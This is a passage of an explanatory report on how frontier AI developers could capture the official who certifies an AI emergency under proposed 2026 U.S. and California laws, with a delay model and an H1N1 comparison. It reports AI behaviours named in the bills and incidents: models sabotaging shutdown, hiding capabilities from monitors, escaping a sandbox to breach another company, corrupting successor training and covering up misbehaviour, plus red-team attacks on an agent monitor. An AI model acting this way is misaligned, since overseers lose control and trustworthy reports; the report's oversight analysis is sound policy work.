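# Industry capture of the body that certifies an AI emergency

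## Who would certify an AI emergency, and what capture means

In 2026 members of Congress and the governor of California proposed laws under which a public official could find that an AI system poses an imminent catastrophe and order its developer to stop. The certifier is the official or body with the legal authority to make that finding, and the declaration is the finding. The orders would go to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Industry capture would occur if those companies, by their own action, steered the certifier's decisions away from the public interest and towards their own.

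The main worry is that capture would delay a declaration. A developer loses money and customers when an official switches its model off, so it has reason to prefer a late declaration, made after the evidence justified one, or none at all. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, a declaration when no emergency exists.

None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026, so nobody has certified an AI emergency under one. Claims about how a certifier would behave therefore rest on the text of the bills, how AI companies deal with outside assessors today, and the record of older industries such as aviation and banking.

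### The finding and the response

A declaration settles whether an emergency exists, but people who agree that the danger is real can still disagree about what to do. Suppose testers discover that a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen, and that no public source provides them. Someone has to judge whether this amounts to an imminent catastrophe. Someone then has to decide whether to shut the model down for everybody, block questions about biology, or bar the developer's own staff from using it while customers keep access.

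Requiring an official to make a finding before ordering a product's withdrawal restrains the government. Withdrawing a product that earns billions is a severe measure, and an official who must write down the facts behind the order will find it harder to use the power as a punishment or a favour. But the requirement also gives industry a reason to influence the official, because if the official never makes the finding, the developer doesn't have to fight an order on the record.

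### The chain in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed design is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) of the U.S. House of Representatives. Section 8 makes the Secretary of Commerce the certifier, who may suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available; action without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape from the control of the developer or user. "Imminent"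 means present or impending, so the Secretary can act before anyone is harmed.

The first evidence of an emergency would come from the developer itself. A frontier developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. A large developer would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule.

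The biggest companies would have an outside assessor as well. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to assess the company's risk controls. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Representative Trahan's office, describes the IVO as having access to unredacted materials "at any time". The bill's operative text promises only "timely" access, on request, to what is "reasonably necessary", and it lets the developer impose reasonable, narrowly tailored security protocols. The IVO reports at least every six months. If it decides that an earlier clean assessment no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplemental report.

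An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of its determination. The bill's text again differs from the summary by the Office of Representative Trahan, this time by more. The duty arises only if the model "fails to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in a way that poses the imminent risk, and the bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, an IVO could therefore conclude that a model poses an imminent risk of mass death, judge its expected medical benefits to be greater, and not have to refer the matter to anyone. This may be a drafting accident, since the definition seems to suit routine assessments better than emergencies. The Secretary's own finding does not involve weighing benefits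 against risks.

A referral obliges the Secretary to do very little. The Secretary receives it "for consideration" of an order, and the bill sets no deadline for that consideration. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement, and may also act without a referral.

If the Secretary does act, the first step is a provisional order. It rests on a preliminary determination made before the formal finding, which makes it the closest thing in the bill to a fast declaration. The developer first gets notice, some kind of hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the danger is too imminent for that. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. During that time, courts may review it only on a constitutional claim.

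The developer then has ten days to apply for an expedited hearing before the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. A decision is due within 30 days of the application.

A final order needs the full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it for further periods of up to 90 days, each on a new finding. The Secretary can issue it only while the provisional order is still in force, and only after ruling on the developer's application or after the ten days have passed without an application. This can leave little time. If the developer applies on day 10, the ruling may come as late as day 40, five days before the provisional order lapses. If the developer applies on day 1 and the ruling comes on day 31, the provisional order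 lapses seven days after the ruling, on day 38. If the provisional order lapses before a final order replaces it, the Secretary may not impose another on the same activity without materially different facts.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court decides otherwise.

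Control over certification matters more because section 8 would be the exclusive means by which any federal officer, "including the President", could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any action outside it. If the Secretary of Commerce were slow to act, no other federal official could lawfully act on that ground in the Secretary's place, unless another statute expressly referred to the section and permitted it.

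The bill is not close to passing. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The five original cosponsors include Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan. A month later, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take it up in September, with new language on keeping models contained. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from 23 November, describes an updated version with embedded access for IVOs, a new Office of AI Security, wider incident reporting and civil penalties for near misses. The provisions described earlier in this section are from the July version. Unless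 Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Homeland Security and California

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) puts the power in another department and attaches it to another question. Its sponsor is Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, with support from both parties according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, working through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, would have to determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. Four kinds of event count:

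- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Some of these thresholds are low. A model that hid one of its abilities from a monitoring system would qualify even if nobody was hurt. But an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened, and a credible warning of an imminent one would not be enough. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act.

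People could dispute whether an event counts as an AI emergency. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lawyers could argue either way about whether that exclusion covers an agent that began inside a test and ended up in another company's systems.

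The developer may petition against an order within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If Homeland Security does not answer within five days, the petition fails and the order stands. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a provisional order lapses if the certifier does not respond. Homeland Security could also issue subpoenas and investigate, powers that the July FRONTIER text does not give Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill and faces the same January deadline. If both bills passed as drafted, they might conflict. The Kill Switch text does not refer to Section 8, so a developer could argue that an order from Homeland Security is really an imminent-risk order issued by a forbidden route.

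California's plan is the least specific about who decides. The recommendations that the Governor of California published on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would give "the state" authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Bureau of AI points out that "emergency" on its own is a standard of judgement rather than a measurement, so whoever holds the power would have to decide under pressure what evidence meets it.

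California already has a legal framework for certifying independent verification organisations, but the shutdown power is not yet law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the framework in September, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which began the work on the recommendations that same month. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

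Federal law could weaken a Californian certifier. The July FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party verification and incident reporting, though it does not list emergency orders. California might keep the right to shut a model down but lose much of the information it would need to decide when to do so. The November update may change this, since Bureau of AI describes it as adding a federal floor for state AI laws.

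Another federal version is at an earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on 19 November. According to Bureau of AI's summary, it includes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries typically acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. His cases concerned firms that used the state to hold off competitors, for example through truck weight limits that suited the railways. The theory fits AI certification imperfectly, because a developer that wants an inattentive certifier is seeking less regulation rather than more. The mechanism still applies,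 because a handful of companies with a great deal at stake organise far more easily than millions of people who each bear a small share of the risk.

Ernesto Dal Bó's survey *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) defines capture broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Its narrow definition is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. A developer that persuades Congress to delete the emergency power has achieved capture in the broad sense. If Congress keeps the power and the developer lobbies the Secretary's staff, the case is closer to the narrow sense.

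On either definition, it is easy to call a decision captured merely because a company liked it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars did this too often. It says that anyone alleging capture should set out what the public interest required, show that the industry intended and acted to push policy away from it, and show that policy shifted as a result.

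Each of these is hard to show for an AI certifier. The public interest has to be judged on what the Secretary could have known at the time. Later events do not prove a refusal right or wrong, because an unlikely disaster sometimes happens and a likely one sometimes doesn't. Intent might show up in company emails, meeting logs or instructions to lobbyists, though many of these records would be private. To show effect, an investigator needs some reason to think that the declaration would have come sooner if the company had left the certifier alone. Comparing similar cases would help, but there may be none.

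Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that industry directs away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly". That is hard to apply to a certifier of AI emergencies, which might face one real decision in a decade. It makes sense to drop the requirement of repetition here and keep the rest of the definition. A single decision can then count as captured if there is evidence of what the public interest was, that industry intended to direct the decision away from it, and that industry's influence had that effect.

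Carpenter and Moss also grade capture by its harm. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulator than without one, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a different agency. The exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act makes strong capture possible. A captured Secretary would block action by officials who might otherwise have found a legal basis for it, and the country could end up worse protected than if Section 8 did not exist. Without the clause, it would seem that an emergency power could only be weakly captured, since a late order is better than none.

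Many late declarations would not involve capture. Suppose the Secretary's staff test whether a model will help with weapons by asking it direct questions, and it refuses them all. It later turns out that the model gives the same help when an agent splits the job into fifty harmless-looking steps. The staff made an honest mistake using the best method they had.

Scarce resources can produce the same delay. If two IVOs sent referrals in the same week to an office with only one team able to check them, one referral would wait. The July bill lets the Under Secretary charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of a public register. Scarcity is evidence of capture if developers lobbied to keep the office small.

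Political control is the hardest to separate from capture. The President can fire the Secretary of Commerce at will, and Smalley describes the current White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI. A Secretary who did not act on a referral because the President dislikes such orders would be obeying an elected superior. That decision might be terrible, and it would suit the developers, but it would be capture only if their own efforts had helped bring it about. Political control can also lead to a hasty order against a company that has annoyed the President.

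### Where a developer could slow the chain

The July text of the FRONTIER Act leaves room for delay at almost every step, though no developer has yet had the chance to use these openings.

| Step | What the bill provides | How a developer could cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | 72 hours from a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred | Leave warning signs uninvestigated, or describe an incident as a routine fault |
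| IVO access | Timely access to what is "reasonably necessary" | Dispute what is necessary; impose slow security procedures |
| IVO determination | The 72-hour clock starts only when the IVO makes up its mind | Ask for more tests; argue that the model's benefits outweigh the risk; lean on the IVO as its client |
| Secretary's consideration | No deadline and no duty to issue an order | Lobby the Secretary; supply the experts, or the future jobs, on which the staff rely |
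| Notice and cure | A chance to fix the problem first, with no fixed length | Offer partial fixes one after another |
| Hearing | Ruling within 30 days; the Secretary bears the burden of proof | Flood the hearing with technical evidence until the provisional order is close to lapsing |
| Renewal and rescission | A new finding for each renewal, at most 90 days apart; an answer to each rescission request within 14 days | Contest every renewal; apply for rescission whenever new facts turn up |

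Delay before the first order would be by far the hardest to detect. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days of issuing an order, publish final orders, and report twice a year on how the power has been used. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish a referral that led to no order, or to tell Congress about it. State attorneys general may opt in to receive referrals, so someone outside the department might know. However, a developer under an order can demand a hearing, apply for rescission and go to court, but the bill offers no similar procedure to someone who believes the Secretary should have acted.

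## How capture delays a declaration

A certifier will rarely be sure that an emergency exists, so it has to declare one when the probability seems high enough. Capture can delay the declaration by making the certifier require a higher probability, or by slowing the arrival of evidence that would raise its estimate. A short calculation shows roughly how much delay each causes.

### A threshold for declaring

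Write C for the cost of a false alarm, L for the loss from a missed emergency, and p for the probability that the emergency is real. Declaring wastes C if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Not declaring has an expected cost of pL. The certifier should declare when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p / (1 − p) > C / L

The left-hand side is the odds of an emergency. If missing an emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the certifier should declare once the odds pass 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and is late if it waits longer.

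Now suppose the certifier counts industry's cost k times over. It waits for odds of kC/L. Suppose also that each week's evidence multiplies the odds by r, where r is how many times likelier that evidence would be in a real emergency than without one. Starting from odds of o, the certifier declares after t weeks:

t = ln(C / (L × o)) / ln r + ln k / ln r

The first term is how long an unbiased certifier waits. The second is the delay that bias adds, and it depends only on the size of the bias and the strength of the evidence.

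The following example uses illustrative numbers. A false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a missed emergency does 9, and the odds of an emergency start at 1 to 99.

| Certifier | Evidence doubles the odds every | Probability needed | Weeks until declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | week | 10% | 3.5 |
| Counts industry's cost five times | week | 36% | 5.8 |
| Unbiased, with slower evidence | two weeks | 10% | 6.9 |
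| Counts industry's cost five times, with slower evidence | two weeks | 36% | 11.6 |

Bias alone delays a declaration by only 2.3 weeks when the certifier gives industry's losses five times their proper weight, because the evidence doubles the odds of an emergency every week. Slower evidence causes a longer delay. If the log odds grow half as fast, the whole wait doubles. With evidence at the normal rate, a certifier would have to give industry's losses eleven times their proper weight to be equally late.

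Bias and restricted evidence together add 8.1 weeks, more than the 5.8 they add separately, because a bias takes twice as long to overcome when evidence comes half as fast. On these numbers, a developer that could manage only one would delay the declaration longer by restricting what the certifier can see.

### When the assumptions fail

Real evidence arrives less evenly than this. If a single incident multiplies the odds of an emergency by a thousand, the biased and unbiased certifiers both declare that day and the bias causes no delay. If evidence stops arriving once the odds reach 1 to 3, the biased certifier never declares, although the unbiased one already has. If some weeks' findings count against an emergency, the formula gives only a rough average for the wait in a real one.

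The formula also assumes that industry bears the whole cost of a false alarm. If industry bears half, and the certifier inflates only that half, a fivefold bias adds 1.6 weeks of delay rather than 2.3.

A more serious problem is that C applies only to false alarms, whereas switching off a model costs its developer revenue even when the danger is real. If the certifier counts that cost in both cases, it declares an emergency when p is greater than kC/L. An unbiased certifier then waits 3.6 weeks, and one with a fivefold bias waits about 7 weeks. At a ninefold bias, the required probability reaches 100%, so the certifier would not declare an emergency however strong the evidence was.

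The sizes of C and L are open to argument. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was on course in August for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn's *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). At that rate, a 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act covering everything the company sells would cost it about $8 billion. If C is that $8 billion and L is the bill's $1 billion threshold for property damage, even an unbiased certifier would wait for odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 89%, before declaring an emergency.

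But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If L is $200 billion, the threshold falls to about 4%.

Lost revenue overstates the public's loss, because many customers would switch to a rival, and an order need not cover every model. Still, a developer could greatly delay a declaration just by persuading the certifier to accept its estimates of C and L. A certifier that sincerely accepts an inflated estimate of C will declare as late as one that favours the industry.

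Finally, the formula compares declaring now with never declaring, but a certifier can also wait a week and look again. Waiting makes sense if better evidence is coming and a catastrophe is unlikely in the meantime. It is risky if a catastrophe could happen soon. If a real emergency has a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe each week, there is a 34% chance that it does so during the 8.1 extra weeks in the last row of the table.

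### Why doing nothing is the easier mistake

A certifier that follows the formula will look wrong most of the time. If it declares as soon as the probability reaches 10%, about nine out of ten of its declarations will be false alarms. The developer will know exactly how much each one cost, its customers will complain, and its lawyers will be able to challenge the order in court. Even a correct declaration can look like a mistake afterwards, because if the order prevents the harm, critics can say the harm would never have happened.

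The consequences of staying silent are much harder to see. Most of the people at risk don't know that they are. Some real emergencies pass without harm by luck, and nobody outside the developer may ever learn of them. Others cause harm that investigators can't trace to a model, as might happen with a pathogen whose maker is never found.

Even an official with no sympathy for the industry may declare late. Suppose officials take the blame for every false alarm, but only one in five missed emergencies comes to light. An official who wants to avoid blame will then act as though L were a fifth of its true size, and will declare exactly as late as the certifier who counts industry's cost five times. A developer can therefore get a late declaration without corrupting anyone.

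Much of this delay comes from the default that an AI model stays on the market until somebody stops it. A new drug stays off the market until the U.S. Food and Drug Administration approves it. Milton Friedman and other economists complained that this made the agency too cautious, because a harmful approval produces visible victims, while patients who die waiting for a good drug never learn that it would have saved them. With the default reversed, the same instinct for avoiding visible mistakes would make an AI certifier too slow to intervene.

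Fear of a later inquiry discourages delay. If a catastrophe follows a written referral, investigators will probably find the referral, and the official who set it aside will struggle to defend that decision. This fear is weaker when there is no record, so a developer who wants delay would prefer that staff never put the warning in writing.

### An agency that hides what it knows

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explain why a warning might not be given. Their model has three parties: Congress, a regulatory agency, and a monopoly whose costs may be low or high. The firm knows its costs but Congress does not, so a low-cost firm can pass itself off as high-cost and collect more than it needs.

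The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's costs and sometimes finds nothing. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency can hide proof but cannot forge it. If the agency reports proof of low costs, Congress cuts the payment and the firm loses its surplus. The firm will therefore pay the agency up to the amount of that surplus to report that it found nothing. Congress can't tell this lie from an honest failure to find anything. A firm with high costs has no surplus to protect, so it has no reason to pay the agency.

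The parallel with an AI certifier is fairly close. Staff could run a test that points to an emergency and file the result as inconclusive. If an agency hid half of the evidence, by weight, in this way, it would produce the 6.9-week wait in the table without changing its official threshold. The developer might reward staff with a future job or a research grant rather than cash.

Laffont and Tirole give Congress two defences. The first is to reward the agency for reporting proof, by enough to beat the firm's offer. The reward can be smaller than the firm's whole stake, because side payments are awkward and risky, which makes a dollar the firm spends worth less than a dollar to the official. But with $8 billion at stake, it is hard to imagine a civil-service bonus large enough. The second defence is to reduce what the firm stands to lose, and so what it is willing to pay. For AI this would favour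 narrow orders, since a developer will fight much less hard over a temporary block on virology questions than over the shutdown of its best model.

Their analysis also implies that a group has more influence when it gains from ignorance than when it gains from disclosure. A developer that wants no declaration only needs proof to be suppressed, while a rival that wants one needs proof to exist. This suggests that capture will cause late declarations more often than false alarms, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can forge evidence. Finding that a model "pursued an unintended goal" involves a lot of judgement, so an official under pressure could bias the finding either way.

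### Would developers want declarations against rivals?

Many critics of the AI companies think the biggest developers want strong government powers because they expect those powers to be used against somebody else. The economist Bruce Yandle named the general pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable argument for the bans. Bootleggers wanted the bans to last because they profited when their legal competitors closed for the day.

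In the formula, this kind of capture makes k smaller than one. If a certifier counted only a fifth of the cost of a false alarm to the incumbents' rival, it would declare against that rival at a probability of 2.2%, after 1.1 weeks. The same certifier could declare too late against the incumbents while declaring too early against everyone else.

Critics most often cast Anthropic as the bootlegger. Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that developers in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he outlined federal legislation but still rejected a pause as infeasible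 and undesirable.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the November plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model can help develop the next one. Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, a power close to the certifier's.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a big developer can absorb but a company with many small custom models cannot. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. According to Kahn, he said Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, through exemptions based on revenue, training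 costs or capability.

Much of this dispute is about where the exemption stops. In October Sacks attacked a bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would treat a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, about a hundred times the bill's threshold.

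Sacks has a point. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that any fixed threshold will come to cover smaller firms as the frontier moves, some of which may be unable to comply. Ball would regulate the largest companies instead of models above a certain size. The FRONTIER Act's duty to retain an IVO works this way, since it depends on revenue and spending.

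Other parts of the charge now look weaker. Erick Erickson's September column in The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), complained that Amodei's first essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. Amodei's November essay does address it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that new rules should not weaken existing liability and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

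That position is more generous than the company's own draft. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) describes the leaked bill as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. It is unclear which position Anthropic would defend in a negotiation.

Anthropic's market position is another reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the race it proposes to slow. A leader might want to preserve its lead, but a 60- to 90-day wait before using each new model to help build its successor would set the leader back the most, unless the companies behind it also had to wait.

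Even if Sacks is right about audits, his argument doesn't easily apply to emergency declarations. A small company pays for an audit every year whether or not its models are dangerous, but an emergency order burdens it only if it receives one. The first models capable of causing a catastrophe will probably belong to the largest developers, so an incumbent that strengthens the certifier is mostly increasing the certifier's power over the incumbent itself.

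Open-weight models are the important exception. Anyone can download and alter them, often removing their safeguards, and Erickson names Meta's as the competitor most exposed to rules that Anthropic favours. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about such systems for reasons unrelated to profit. Safety advocates and closed-model companies, the Baptists and bootleggers in this case, would therefore make the same complaint. A certifier that received a warning about an open-weight model from a closed-model competitor should test the model rather than dismiss the warning because of who sent it.

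The July 2026 letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies is harder to explain as a commercial strategy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request that the U.S. government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were asking for the means to slow their own employers. Some may own shares in those companies, so self-interest is still possible, but they didn't ask for action against a rival.

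The interests of staff and management can also diverge. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen people, reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. A certifier might therefore get its first warning from an engineer whose employer would have preferred to delay it.

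We can't tell from this how a company will behave when the order is directed at it. Supporting an emergency power in principle demands little of a company, and VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws. Anthropic has done some things that cost money, such as delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks, but it chose the length and timing of that delay. A developer could sincerely want the certifier to exist and still dispute every piece of evidence when its own product is at risk. It could also get what it needs earlier, while Congress is writing the law. Carney (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that business has no need to capture rules that it created.

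Sacks's own view could also delay a declaration. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). An official who agreed might start from odds of 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 99, and would then declare 3.3 weeks later in the example. The delay would be capture only if developers had encouraged that belief.

### The swine flu accusation

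The best-known claim that industry hurried an official body into declaring an emergency concerns the World Health Organization (WHO). In June 2009 its Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared H1N1 influenza (swine flu) a pandemic after consulting an Emergency Committee of outside experts. Several governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, so the companies stood to gain from a declaration, whereas an AI developer under investigation would lose from one. Most cases were milder than governments had feared, and some countries had millions of doses left over.

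In 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter published an investigation in the *BMJ*, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*. They found that experts who had helped write WHO's guidance on preparing for a pandemic had done paid work for Roche and GlaxoSmithKline. Both companies sold antiviral drugs, which the guidance encouraged governments to stockpile. WHO had not published these interests. It had also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret, saying this shielded them from outside pressure.

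A committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg reviewed WHO's response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and reported in 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance and said that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. The review was not fully independent, because WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, had convened it, but it strongly criticised WHO for keeping the names of Emergency Committee members secret during the pandemic, disclosing too little about conflicts of interest, and having no consistent way to measure a pandemic's severity.

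The two sets of findings are compatible. Cohen and Carter showed that some advisers had financial ties to companies that could profit, but not that the advice would have been different without those ties, which a finding of capture requires.

It is also doubtful that the declaration was a false alarm. WHO's pandemic phases measured how widely a virus was spreading, and this one had spread worldwide. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and Fatimah Dawood and colleagues later estimated that the virus killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in the first year. The argument was about severity, which the phases did not measure. The AI Kill Switch Act sets low thresholds for some incidents, which could lead to a similar argument.

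The accusation was very hard to answer because WHO kept the committee members' names and declared interests secret until August 2010, when it announced that the pandemic was over. The affair may also have made WHO slower to act in later outbreaks. Ebola was spreading in West Africa by March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until August. Some observers attribute part of that delay to the criticism it had received over swine flu.

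## Developers' control over what the certifier can see

During the swine flu pandemic, WHO could compare reports from laboratories in dozens of countries. A certifier of AI emergencies may depend on a single company for its early evidence, and an order would apply to that same company. The company could double the certifier's wait by releasing evidence half as fast.

### Where the first evidence would be

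Developers use their strongest models for their own work before they sell them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise during this internal use, often long before release. Its examples are a model that sets itself running inside the company without permission and one that corrupts the training of its successor. A tester who receives only the finished product would start work after either had happened.

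The unreleased model itself would be the best evidence of what it can do. Training records might show that the company had been rewarding it for evading a monitor. Logs of internal use would record what it did with employees' passwords and computers, and the incident file might show how often it had escaped. Nobody can learn any of this by questioning the public chatbot.

Developers also miss some evidence. In October METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published the results of a three-week attack on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a safety group, carried out the attack and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. METR also warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. A company can't pass on a warning that its monitors never recorded,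 so some evidence will reach the certifier late even if no one withholds it.

### What each level of access reveals

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send a model questions will miss a lot. They wanted auditors to also have access to the model's inner workings and to related documents, code and data. The table breaks access into finer levels.

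| Access | What an assessor can learn | What the assessor still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user's account | Whether the released product helps with a dangerous request | Unreleased models; what the model would do without its safeguards |
| The finished model before release | Dangerous abilities, before customers have them | What happened during training and internal use |
| The model with safeguards off and its raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem | What it could do for someone who defeats the filters; whether it reasons about deceiving people | Plans that it doesn't write down; how the company uses it |
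| The weights | Abilities that emerge after retraining; internal signs of deception, where methods exist to find them | What the model has already done |
| Training records and earlier versions of the model | When a behaviour appeared, and what may have encouraged it | Events after training |
| Logs of internal use, monitoring and incidents | Whether the model has misbehaved, and how staff responded | Anything the monitors missed or staff never wrote down |
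| Employee-like access: internal tools, documents, chat and colleagues | Staff doubts, informal warnings, and which records to ask for | Whatever the company keeps from most of its own employees |

How much access a certifier needs depends on the danger. Questioning a model with its safeguards off could tell a certifier most of what it needs to know about whether the model gives working instructions for making a pathogen. Loss of control is harder to test for, because a model may detect the test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research also point out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A certifier could not check those procedures by questioning the model.

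### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Outside assessors already had some access to unreleased models at the start of 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could include in the public version.

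In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised much the same. Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

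A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The companies' announcements, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show that the assessors' remits differ considerably.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; free conversation only with employees whom OpenAI has approved |
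| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers that run only |
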